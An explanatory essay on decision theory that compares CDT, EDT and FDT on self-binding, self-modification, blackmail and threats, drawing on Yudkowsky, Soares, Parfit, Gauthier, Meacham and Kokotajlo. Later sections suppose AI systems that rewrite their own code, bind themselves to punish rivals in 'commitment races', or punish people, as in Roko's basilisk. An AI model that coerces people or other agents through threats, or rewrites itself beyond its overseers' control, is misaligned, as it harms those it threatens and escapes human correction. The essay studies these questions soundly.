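A more suspicious mind reader might refuse to pay both people who follow X on Wednesday and people who gave it up because X recommended doing so. An adherent would then gain nothing by deliberately giving up X. Hiring a hypnotist or tossing a coin wouldn't help, because X would have recommended that too. She would be paid only if she lost her theory in some other way, such as through a blow to the head.

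The adherent has a loophole if the mind reader checks only the most recent change. She can switch from X to some theory Y that will in turn recommend switching to Z. By Wednesday she holds Z, which she chose by Y, though she has had to change theories twice. A mind reader who traces her whole history would close the loophole.

The theories disagree if the mind reader relies on a forecast. Suppose that on Monday, before the warning, she copies everyone's mind. On Wednesday she uses the copies to predict who has given up X, and pays those people. This is Newcomb's problem with "change" in place of "take one box". If her forecasts are reliable and *M* is large enough, followers of EDT and FDT change and collect the money. Followers of CDT reason that nothing they do on Tuesday can affect a copy made on Monday, so they keep their theory and get nothing.

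| Whom the mind reader refuses to pay | Can an adherent of X get paid by changing on Tuesday? |
|---|---|
| People who follow X on Wednesday | Yes |
| People who followed X on Monday | No |
| People who follow X on Wednesday or left it on X's advice | Only if the mind reader overlooks earlier changes |
| People whose Monday copy suggests they will keep X | Yes, but CDT advises against paying for the change |

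### Has she really left?

Suppose a follower of FDT switches to another decision method on Tuesday because FDT recommended it. On Wednesday she no longer decides by FDT's method, so she is no longer an adherent. She is like a patient whose doctor has sent her to a specialist. She took the doctor's advice, but she is now the specialist's patient, and the specialist may disagree with the doctor about what she should do next.

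Bensinger, however, views FDT as a theory about outputs. If the new procedure always produces the outputs that FDT recommends, then on his view she has never given FDT up.

If the mind reader doesn't object, FDT recommends that a follower change with a timer that will restore FDT on Thursday, when the scan is over, because she loses less by changing temporarily. She then puts her theory aside for only a day. But a thorough mind reader would find the timer and might refuse to pay. In that case she must change permanently. From Wednesday on she is no longer a follower of FDT, and she won't use it even to ask whether leaving it was a good idea.

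### Paying to be bound

An agent can have a reason to abandon her theory even when nobody is looking for its adherents. Yudkowsky and Soares give figures for Parfit's hitchhiker that show how strong the reason can be. The driver can tell whether a promise is sincere with 99 per cent accuracy. Being left in the desert is as bad for the hitchhiker as losing $1,000,000, and paying the driver in the city costs $1,000. The expected losses are

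0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 for someone who would pay, and

0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for someone who would not.

A follower of CDT who understands herself knows that she would keep her money once she reached the city. Before the driver judges her, she should therefore be willing to spend up to $979,010 on a device that will force her to pay, because having it would cause the driver to believe her. Once she is in the city, she should be willing to spend almost $1,000 to have the device removed. A follower of FDT doesn't need the device, because she would pay the driver anyway.

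The driver needn't be especially perceptive, because with these stakes binding is worth something whenever the driver is right more than about 50.03 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky argues that if other people can foresee our choices at all, CDT's calculations are at least slightly wrong.

A defender of CDT can point out that the hitchhiker differs from Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he expected the Sirens to change what he wanted. The hitchhiker's wishes never change. In both the desert and the city, she would most like to be rescued and keep her money. She binds herself in order to influence the driver, and in the city there is no longer anyone to influence.

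Yudkowsky uses Newcomb's problem to answer this defence. The predictor treats people who committed themselves in advance to taking one box exactly like people who decide to do so on the spot. Anything a person gives up to commit herself is therefore wasted if she could have made the same choice without the commitment. He concedes that a causal theorist will see a difference, because only the person who commits in advance causes the box to be full. He thinks this difference shouldn't matter to someone who cares only about outcomes.

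Followers of EDT also have reasons to bind themselves, even without a predictor. In a case Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda, volunteers drink one of two sodas, assigned at random. One causes an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the other for vanilla. Those who drank the chocolate soda will receive $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream will receive $1,000. In earlier trials, 90 per cent of the people who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

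After drinking, a follower of EDT values chocolate ice cream at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so she eats chocolate. But before she drinks, committing to a flavor is no evidence about which soda she will get, so a commitment to vanilla is worth $501,000 to her and a commitment to chocolate is worth $500,000. She would therefore pay to stop herself from making the choice EDT will recommend an hour later.

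### What a follower of CDT would become

A device that makes someone pay one driver is useful only once. A follower of CDT who expects to meet many drivers and predictors would do better to change her whole decision procedure, and Soares and Fallenstein work out which procedure she would change to.

They imagine a program that will play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, with the same scores as in the game between programs that can read each other's code. At time 1 the program may rewrite itself. At time 2 someone copies it, at time 3 each copy may rewrite itself, and at time 4 the two play.

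At time 1, CDT recommends becoming a program that cooperates with its copy, because the copy will inherit the change and each will score 2 instead of 1. If the program misses this chance, CDT recommends no change at time 3, because the copy is by then a separate program that won't be affected if this one rewrites itself. The program has the same goals at both times, but rewriting itself has different effects.

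Soares and Fallenstein conclude that CDT recommends becoming an agent that from then on makes the choices that causal reasoning, at the moment of the change, would have judged best. This successor is often called son-of-CDT. An agent who makes the change on Tuesday will pay any driver who assesses her afterwards. She will also take one box from a predictor who studies her on Wednesday, because Tuesday's change affected what the predictor found.

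But if another predictor filled a second pair of boxes on Monday, she will take both of those, even if she faces the two pairs on the same afternoon. She will also take both boxes if a predictor makes his forecast on Wednesday from a copy of her old code, since her change didn't alter the copy. Anyone with the old code can therefore keep setting problems in which son-of-CDT does badly. Soares and Fallenstein give this as a reason not to build an AI system that follows CDT and trust it to repair its own decision theory.

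A defender of CDT needn't see this as a failed repair, because she thinks it was always right to take both boxes from Monday's predictor. The successor treats predictions differently from FDT, since it includes only the commitments that a follower of CDT had causal reasons to make on Tuesday.

Yudkowsky had made a stronger claim about Reena, a follower of CDT who can make binding resolutions. She doesn't know which problems she will meet, so she resolves to do whatever Gloria would do in any decision-determined problem. Yudkowsky says this turns her wholly into Gloria. But in his argument, Reena is planning for predictors who haven't yet made their predictions. She has no causal reason to extend her resolution to predictions already made, so she seems to become son-of-CDT instead. The abstract of his paper claims only that followers of CDT and EDT would choose to imitate TDT "on a large class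 of problems".

### Theories that recommend themselves

Yudkowsky calls a way of deciding reflectively inconsistent if an agent who uses it wishes she had a different one. He admits he has never seen a formal method for comparing the expected utility of two decision procedures, so the argument has to proceed one problem at a time, or by classes of problem whose structure is simple enough.

He argues that followers of CDT have no reason to change in action-determined problems, where outcomes depend only on what people have already done. Gloria has no reason to change in decision-determined problems, because she already makes the decision that leads to the best outcome. He intends TDT to agree with Gloria whenever its follower fully understands such a problem. If TDT does agree with her, it will also be reflectively consistent in those problems. This argument does not prove that TDT is reflectively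 consistent, and it assumes that Gloria has a correct list of what each decision leads to, which is impossible in some of the problems with embedded copies.

Yudkowsky and Soares also limit the corresponding claim for FDT, writing that it is reflectively stable in fair problems "so far as we know". They illustrate this with a blackmail letter, but the reasoning also applies to the hitchhiker. On reaching the city, a follower of FDT might consider switching to CDT for five minutes to keep her $1,000. She imagines that her decision function outputs "switch". The driver would then probably have foreseen it and left her in the desert, so she doesn't switch.

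Without the words "in fair problems" the claim would be false, since FDT recommends giving it up when a mind reader is about to scan for its followers, and even with those words it may be doubtful. Suppose the predictor in a Newcomb problem has simulated another follower of FDT, who took one box, and has therefore filled box B for everyone. Suppose also that a real follower may change her procedure before she sees the boxes, and that the simulated one could not. She will take only B and get $1,000,000 if she keeps FDT, but she will get $1,001,000 if she becomes someone who takes both, because her change has no bearing on what the simulated agent did. FDT therefore recommends the change if it costs less than $1,000.

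In this problem, people's payoffs depend only on what they do. Yudkowsky and Soares could still call it unfair, as they call the game where the aim is to act differently from a copy of Fiona. But then nobody can fully check the claim of stability until someone defines fairness.

### Is it the agent's fault that she can't bind herself?

Philosophers have also blamed the agent's circumstances. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne did so in 2004, when discussing a case called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. The value of each piece to her is proportional to its size, and the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which has a value of −10 to her.

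Eve believes that her decision about one piece has no bearing on her decisions about the others. Taking this piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite number, so both CDT and EDT recommend taking it. The same is true of every other piece, so she takes them all and ends up at −9. If she could bind herself, she would accept the first hundred pieces and refuse the rest, getting nearly all of the apple and staying in Eden. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that people who can't bind themselves can be exploited in this way, and that this doesn't show their theory is wrong.

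Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, states this defence as a general principle and rejects it. The principle is that a theory's counterintuitive results don't count against it if they arise only for agents who can't bind themselves. He argues that an Eve who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different problem, and that a theory's success in that problem doesn't excuse its failure when she can't bind herself. Being able to bind oneself is desirable, but so is being omniscient, and we wouldn't excuse a theory's bad advice to ordinary people on the grounds that omniscient people would have done well.

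Meacham's committal decision theory would have saved Eve, which weakens the excuse. Under this theory, an agent should follow the plan that looked best given her initial beliefs, even if she never made that plan. Eve would then stop in time without having to bind herself.

Meacham admits that this theory has odd results of its own. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the company at a bar but will probably drink if she goes. The best plan is to go and stay sober, so the theory recommends going. The evidential version also recommends taking only one box in the transparent Newcomb's problem, which many people will find odd.

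Even if we accepted the excuse, it wouldn't fully protect CDT. Meacham imagines a Newcomb predictor who made her forecast before the agent was born. No commitment the agent makes can affect that forecast, so even a follower of CDT who can bind herself takes both boxes and gets $1,000. A follower of EDT takes one box without needing to bind herself. If the boxes are transparent, she can commit to taking one box before she looks, and treat the commitment as evidence that B is full. So the ability to bind oneself is worth more to followers of EDT than to followers of CDT, at least against very early predictors.

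Meacham also has a more careful test of whether a theory recommends itself. A theory passes if the choices its follower would make, across all the problems she might face, are among those the theory ranks highest. He excludes agents who expect to forget things, change their values or stray from the theory, since any theory might recommend restraining them. EDT and CDT both fail the test. The test compares patterns of choice, and two people can reach the same pattern by different methods. There is therefore nothing for the test to compare when a mind reader scans for a method, and Meacham can leave her out without defining fairness.

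### Does wanting to change count against a theory?

Yudkowsky thinks a theory sometimes does tell its adherents to give it up. He takes the Alphabetical Box to show that even a perfectly good theory can recommend its own replacement. He counts the wish to change as a criticism of the theory only if the problem is fair and the theory's followers do worse in the long run and can foresee this. He argues that CDT's followers are in this position whenever other people can partly predict what they will do, but he does not claim to have shown that CDT is irrational.

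Yudkowsky and Soares are less cautious, and expect the correct theory to endorse its own use. They give CDT some credit for revealing its own flaws, but think that a theory whose followers should drop it as soon as they can is a poor candidate for the theory of rational choice. They report that two causal theorists, Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept the result.

Causal theorists can defend this in much the same way that Garfinkel defended giving the builder and the twin different advice. They can say that the same standard makes it rational to bind oneself in the desert and to keep the money in the city if one is still free. Joyce's Rachel wishes she were the sort of person who refuses the $1,000, but says she is only wishing for better options. Yudkowsky replies that her wish is about how she decides, because she would be satisfied to be anyone who leaves the $1,000 behind, whatever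 their genes or way of thinking.

Yudkowsky invents Abby to show how someone could be mistaken about such a wish. Because of a fault in her brain, whenever she has exactly four options, the first in alphabetical order seems to her the only sensible choice. When she can choose between a ninety per cent chance of $10,000 and three worse gambles, she takes an eight per cent chance of $100, because "eight" comes first alphabetically. Abby can see that people without her fault end up about $9,000 richer on average, but she might still insist that their choice is irrational because it feels absurd to her. Yudkowsky thinks causal theorists do much the same when they reject one-boxing because it seems absurd by the standards they already hold.

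Abby illustrates well how people can use one part of their thinking to correct another, but she illustrates less well what is wrong with CDT. She could choose the better gamble now and be richer for it, so a follower of CDT would also tell her that she is choosing badly. The hitchhiker, by contrast, can't make herself better off by paying once she is in the city.

Still, the hitchhiker's wish to change is more awkward for CDT than the wish to escape a scan. To escape the scan, a follower of CDT needs only a method like Nora's, which still leads to the choices CDT recommends. But according to CDT, the hitchhiker should spend up to $979,010 to make sure that she later acts against CDT's recommendation. Burgess and Joyce can accept this because they don't think a rational person must always be glad to remain free to choose rationally.

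## Can the choice of a decision theory be blackmailed?

The mind reader who scans for adherents follows a fixed rule, so an adherent can only adapt to her. A blackmailer wants something and targets people he expects to give in.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both himself and his victim. He has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the victim wires him $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, even he can't stop it. He doesn't want to incriminate himself, so he starts the program only if he predicts that the victim will pay. The program then sends her a letter.

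Followers of CDT and EDT pay when the letter arrives, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so he can safely blackmail them. If he always predicts correctly, each of them would pay up to $1,000 beforehand for a way to commit herself to refusing.

A follower of FDT refuses to pay even if she hasn't bound herself in advance. The blackmailer predicts her decision function's output on receiving the letter. If it is "pay", he starts the program and gets his $1,000, and if it is "refuse", he leaves her alone. She reasons this way even with the letter in her hand, just as she leaves the $1,000 behind in the transparent Newcomb's problem when she can see the million.

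Suppose the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, and let *e* be the probability that he wrongly expects a refuser to pay. Someone who would pay loses $1,000. Someone who would refuse loses *e* × $1,000,000 on average, so refusing is better when

*e* × $1,000,000 < $1,000, that is, when *e* is below 0.1 per cent.

If the chance of error is 0.09 per cent, refusing costs $900 on average, and a follower of FDT refuses even if she knows that the letter in front of her was a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares add that she would pay if the chance were 0.011 per cent. This conflicts with their calculation, because refusing would then cost only $110. They probably meant 0.11 per cent, at which refusing costs $1,100.

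More generally, refusing is the better policy when *e* is less than the demand divided by the harm. Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar case in which the demand is much larger relative to the harm. A researcher has the source code of a program that trades shares. He can release a virus that will cost himself and the program $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million within a day. Refusing is the better policy here if *e* is below about 67 per cent. A policy of refusing is therefore harder to justify when the demand is small and the threatened harm is enormous, because refusing is then better only if the blackmailer hardly ever errs.

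### When does a threat pay?

Let *g* be what a threatener gains if his victim complies, and *k* what it costs him to carry out the threat. Let *q* be the probability he gives to her complying. If he is certain to carry out the threat when she refuses, making it is worth

*q* × *g* − (1 − *q*) × *k*.

Leaving her alone is worth nothing, so the threat pays when

*q* > *k* ÷ (*g* + *k*).

| | *g* | *k* | How sure of compliance he must be |
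|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | more than 99.9% |
| The virus | $100 million | $150 million | more than 60% |

If the victim refuses, a threatener who hasn't bound himself loses *k* by carrying out the threat and nothing by backing down. Unless he has a reputation to protect, he backs down, and a victim who knows this can ignore him. The blackmailer avoids this problem by writing a program he can't stop.

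If carrying out the threat would leave him no worse off, the formula gives no protection, because he will threaten anyone who might comply. Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons*, calls this a warning. He defines "I shall do X unless you do Y" as a warning if X would be worse only for the hearer, and as a threat if X would be worse for both. For example, a landlord who can easily find another tenant gives a warning when he says he will evict a tenant who doesn't pay the rent, and a tenant who refuses to pay on principle will lose her flat.

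Refusers can also protect other people. If the mechanical blackmailer can't tell refusers from payers, his scheme loses money once more than about one in a thousand of his targets refuses. With the virus, the threshold is 40 per cent. CDT followers who live among enough refusers therefore escape blackmail without refusing anything themselves. But if the blackmailer can tell the two groups apart, he threatens only the payers.

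### Threatening someone over her theory

A threatener might say, "Adopt theory Z, or I will harm you." The box seller, for example, could use such a threat to get more people to adopt orthodox CDT.

Someone who adopts a theory under threat may go on paying for the rest of her life. Suppose Z requires her to hand over $1,000 whenever the threatener asks, and he will ask 500 times, for a total gain of $500,000. If carrying out the threat would cost each of them $1,000,000, as in mechanical blackmail, the threat is worth making even if he is only about 67 per cent sure that she will comply.

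Once he has made the threat, CDT and EDT both recommend adopting Z, because losing $500,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. Anyone who can make a big enough credible threat can therefore get followers of either theory to abandon it, by the theory's own standards. FDT recommends refusing if the threatener forecasts well enough. Because he is now asking for so much, the chance that he wrongly threatens a refuser only has to be below 50 per cent for refusing to be the better policy.

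He could also tell someone who still gives in to threats but is thinking of stopping, "Become a refuser, and I will harm you anyway." If the threat works, he keeps getting payments she would otherwise have stopped making, and the formula applies as before. She has then given in to a threat about whether to give in to threats. A policy of refusing ordinary demands but yielding to demands about the policy itself is therefore little use, since he can put his demand in that form. If she becomes a refuser despite the threat, he gains nothing by harming her, and does so only if he has already committed himself to it or wants to impress someone else.

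### Threatener or fixed punisher?

Refusing deters a threatener because he threatens only people he thinks are likely to comply, but it doesn't deter a punisher who follows a fixed rule. So FDT can recommend giving up FDT to escape a fixed punisher, but it recommends keeping FDT against a competent threatener.

An adherent may not know whether she is dealing with a threatener or a fixed punisher, because both can make the same announcement. If people give in to fixed punishers, a threatener also has a reason to pose as one, by convincing his victims that he hates their theory and would harm them whatever they did.

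Let *r* be the probability, before any demand arrives, that the adherent will meet a fixed punisher rather than a threatener. Suppose complying costs her $1,000 and the harm costs her $1,000,000. If threateners never mistake a refuser for a payer, refusing costs her *r* × $1,000,000 on average, so complying is the better policy even if *r* is only slightly above 0.1 per cent.

Suppose *r* is 0.04 per cent and threateners mistakenly threaten refusers 0.04 per cent of the time. Refusing then costs about $800 on average, which is less than $1,000, so it is the better policy. But a refuser who receives a demand will suffer the harm if she refuses. Competent threateners leave refusers alone, so the demand has come from either a fixed punisher or a threatener who has made a mistake, with about equal probability. FDT still recommends refusing, because it compares the policies as they looked before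 the demand arrived.

Even if she knows that the rule is fixed, she may need to know why it exists. Suppose a machine that nobody can alter scans people for theory X and harms its adherents. Refusing to give up X won't change what the machine does. But its builder may have made it to drive people away from X, and might not have built it if he had expected them to keep the theory. In that case, their willingness to give up X is part of the reason the machine exists. If he built it out of hatred for X, their policy made no difference, though the machine may work in exactly the same way.

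Roko's basilisk, named after the LessWrong user who posted the idea in 2010, is the best-known supposed threat of this kind. In the usual telling, a future superintelligent AI punishes people who knew that it might exist and didn't help to build it. The punishment can't change whether they helped, so the AI gains only if people foresaw the punishment and acted on it. TDT's adherents treat their own choices as linked to other agents' forecasts of them, so holding TDT seems to invite the threat. Yudkowsky and Soares's reply to the blackmail letter applies here too. If an adherent would refuse, an AI that foresees this gains nothing from a policy of punishing her, and punishing her would use some of its resources. Also, probably nobody today can predict a particular future AI well enough for her behaviour to depend on what it would really do. The reply doesn't cover an AI that values punishment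 for its own sake, but such an AI would have no special reason to target adherents of TDT.

### Can the threatener bind himself first?

A threatener can try to overcome refusal by committing to his threat before his targets have settled on refusing. Suppose he sends the same irrevocable threat to everybody, without predicting how anyone will respond. Each recipient is then in the same position as someone facing a fixed punisher, and FDT recommends complying if that is less bad than the threatened harm.

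But the blackmailer has to decide whether to bind himself, and he will want to know how many people give in to irrevocable threats. If he binds himself because he expects most of them to comply, his decision does depend on their policy. If he expects enough of them to refuse even then, he would lose money by binding himself. Under FDT, who acted first matters less than whether he took the victims' policy into account.

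A case that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail shows this from the victim's side. The researcher with the virus has a copy of the trading program's original code. After he obtains it, but before he decides whether to release the virus, the program can rewrite itself so that it can never pay him. He knows this, and if the program would make the change, he can work that out from the old code and will leave the program alone.

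CDT recommends against the change, because nothing the program does now can affect the copy the researcher is studying. If he concludes from the copy that the program will pay, he will release the virus, and a program that can't pay will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a follower of CDT could be willing to pay $49 million to prevent the change. Even a program that uses CDT to choose whole policies in advance gives in to the researcher. FDT recommends the change, because the program and its copy will make the same decision.

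### Parfit and Gauthier on threats

Parfit discussed the same kind of contest in *Reasons and Persons*. He imagined people who can't conceal their dispositions and who never do what they believe will be worse for them. One of them could gain by becoming a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out his threats. The others would have to give him the largest share of everything, and he might make them his slaves. They could protect themselves by becoming threat-ignorers, because he wouldn't threaten people he knew would ignore his threats.

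In Parfit's example, two men share a desert island, and one of them is a threat-fulfiller with a bomb that would kill them both. He uses it to enslave the other, who frees himself by becoming a threat-ignorer. One day the threat-fulfiller forgets the change and threatens to set off the bomb unless the other man gives him a coconut. The threat-ignorer refuses, and both die. Parfit thinks it was rational for the man to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to ignore this threat. His refusal is much like that of an FDT follower who refuses to pay after receiving a blackmail letter by mistake, and defenders of FDT call the follower's refusal rational.

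The philosopher David Gauthier, who tried to derive morality from self-interest, thought that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is good for the agent to have. According to Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Gauthier once accepted that refusing the coconut was rational. He later said that people need not stick to a disposition that has turned out to make their lives worse.

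Parfit answers this by changing the story. Suppose the man would have died long ago if he hadn't become a threat-ignorer. Suppose too that a rescue party has just landed, so he will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. His disposition has still done him more good than harm, so Gauthier's revised view implies that he should refuse and die. Gauthier could avoid this conclusion by asking only whether the disposition is useful at the moment of acting. But he wanted to show that it is rational to keep our promises, and it can be useful to lose one's trustworthiness just long enough to break a promise.

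A second example is a stronger objection to Gauthier's view than to FDT. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who watches him take it, sees that threats are useless. While he is insane, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit says that taking the drug was rational and burning the manuscripts was not, but on Gauthier's view both acts are rational. A defender of FDT can agree with Parfit, since the robber's actions don't depend on whether the manuscripts burn.

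Gauthier also changed his mind about threats. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) holds that it is rational to keep a commitment only if the whole course of action leaves the agent better off than she would have been without making it. Promises usually pass this test. A farmer who gets help with her harvest by promising to help a neighbour with his is still ahead after she keeps her word. But someone who carries out a failed threat loses *k*, and would have lost nothing by not making it. Gauthier concludes that carrying out such a threat is normally irrational, and that a rational person who realizes this can't sincerely make it. He admits that this undermines his earlier defence of deterrence.

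The result changes if the threat is part of a policy. A firm may lose money each time it retaliates against a competitor who cuts prices, but still be better off than it would be without the policy. A threatener who has succeeded *n* times can rationally carry out one failed threat if *n* × *g* is greater than *k*. The mechanical blackmailer would need more than a thousand successes for every failure, which matches the 99.9 per cent confidence he needs before making a threat.

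Gauthier's test still excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, where carrying out the threat would lose more than the whole policy could ever gain. He suggests that the rational response to a threatener may be to adopt a policy of resisting, and that threats "might prove altogether irrational" in a world of fully rational people. This suggestion depends on threateners expecting resistance before they commit to carrying out their threats.

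### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents may rush to bind themselves before their opponents do. He is concerned with consequentialists, his term for agents who choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. They are bullies, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. They are also cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect.

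In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve. Kokotajlo argues that among consequentialists, whoever commits first can dictate terms to the rest. He counts an agent as second if, when it chooses, it has already learned or worked out what the other has committed to, regardless of who acted earlier in time. Agents therefore have a reason to commit before thinking very hard about each other.

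Sometimes both sides will commit without knowing about the other's commitment, like two drivers who throw out their steering wheels at the same time. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies severely. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

These could clash if, for example, they must divide 100 acres and one of them can use only 50. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives them 50 acres each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so the one that can use all 100 acres gets about 67 and the other gets about 33. If each favours the solution that gives it more, their demands add up to about 117 acres, and each regards the other as a bully and attacks.

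Kokotajlo isn't sure this is a big problem. He accepts that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people today, but he points out that an AI could bind itself just by changing its code.

Defenders of TDT reply that a sensible agent wouldn't be so rigid. It could accept an unfair demand only some of the time, as in the $10 bargaining game. An agent that thinks 50 acres is fair would grant the demand for 67 a little less than 75 per cent of the time. The other side would then average just under 50 acres, so it would have no reason to ask for more. The agent would average about 25 acres, compared with 33 if it always gave in, but the disagreement wouldn't lead to war.

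An agent of this kind isn't a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense, since it would get more land by always giving in once the other side has committed itself. But an opponent can threaten the agent over its policy, by finding out what the agent considers fair and punishing it more severely the further that is from the opponent's own view. The agent is then like the person who will be harmed for becoming a refuser. It should stand firm if it expects opponents to adapt to its policy, and give way if it expects to meet opponents who have already committed themselves. Some people expect any sufficiently intelligent agents to settle this without a fight, but nobody has shown that they would all settle it in the same way.

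Another idea is to avoid learning what the other side has done. A blindfolded driver can't see his opponent throw out a steering wheel, so the move won't make him swerve. The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, from April 2025, similarly proposed that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) shouldn't simulate its opponent until it has made its own commitment. Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster. Refusing to look is also risky, because two blindfolded drivers who both throw out their steering wheels will crash.

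Other researchers accept that commitments may clash and try to limit the damage. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way parties bargain that leave them all better off however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. For example, two sides could agree that if their demands prove incompatible, each will forfeit money instead of going to war. This helps both, provided that neither demands more because failure is now less harmful. An agent that has already bound itself to fight may be unable to accept such an arrangement, and part of the agenda covers how that could happen and how to prevent it. CLR also plans to test how current AI systems handle bargaining problems, though it is unsure how much the results will reveal about future systems.

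### Does updateless choice end the race?

An updateless agent chooses its policy before it observes anything, so a later threat can't change that policy, and the agent doesn't need to bind itself. But which policy looks best to it depends on its prior beliefs about the agents it will meet.

Suppose two updateless agents must each stand firm or give way. An agent that stands firm gains $100 million if the other gives way and loses $150 million if the other stands firm too. An agent that gives way gets nothing. Standing firm is worthwhile if an agent is more than 60 per cent sure the other will give way, just as it was for the researcher with the virus. If each starts out 70 per cent sure that the other will give way, both stand firm and lose $150 million.

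The two agents may discover that they are heading for a clash while they can still avoid it. If either had a policy of giving way then, it would lose nothing. But each may have ruled that policy out at the start, because it would reward any opponent that stood firm. FDT helps if the two agents know that they are computing the same function from the same beliefs, because each can then see that standing firm means a clash. If their beliefs differ, the function has different inputs, and neither can assume that the other will reach the same answer.

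So whether an updateless agent can be blackmailed depends on her prior beliefs. This is also true of a single victim who doesn't know whether she will face a threatener or a fixed punisher. If the demand is $1,000, the threatened harm is $1,000,000, and threateners never err, she refuses when her prior probability of meeting a fixed punisher is 0.05 per cent and pays when it is 0.2 per cent. A threatener who knows that her figure is 0.2 per cent can safely blackmail her, even though he can't change that figure by binding himself now.

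Real agents can't work out all the consequences of their beliefs at once, so they must also decide how long to think before they fix a policy. An agent that thinks for a long time may work out what others have committed to and be tempted to accommodate them, but one that stops early may commit itself to something foolish. Kokotajlo gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He asks how badly that would have gone if she could have bound herself to do it. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't bind himself to this.
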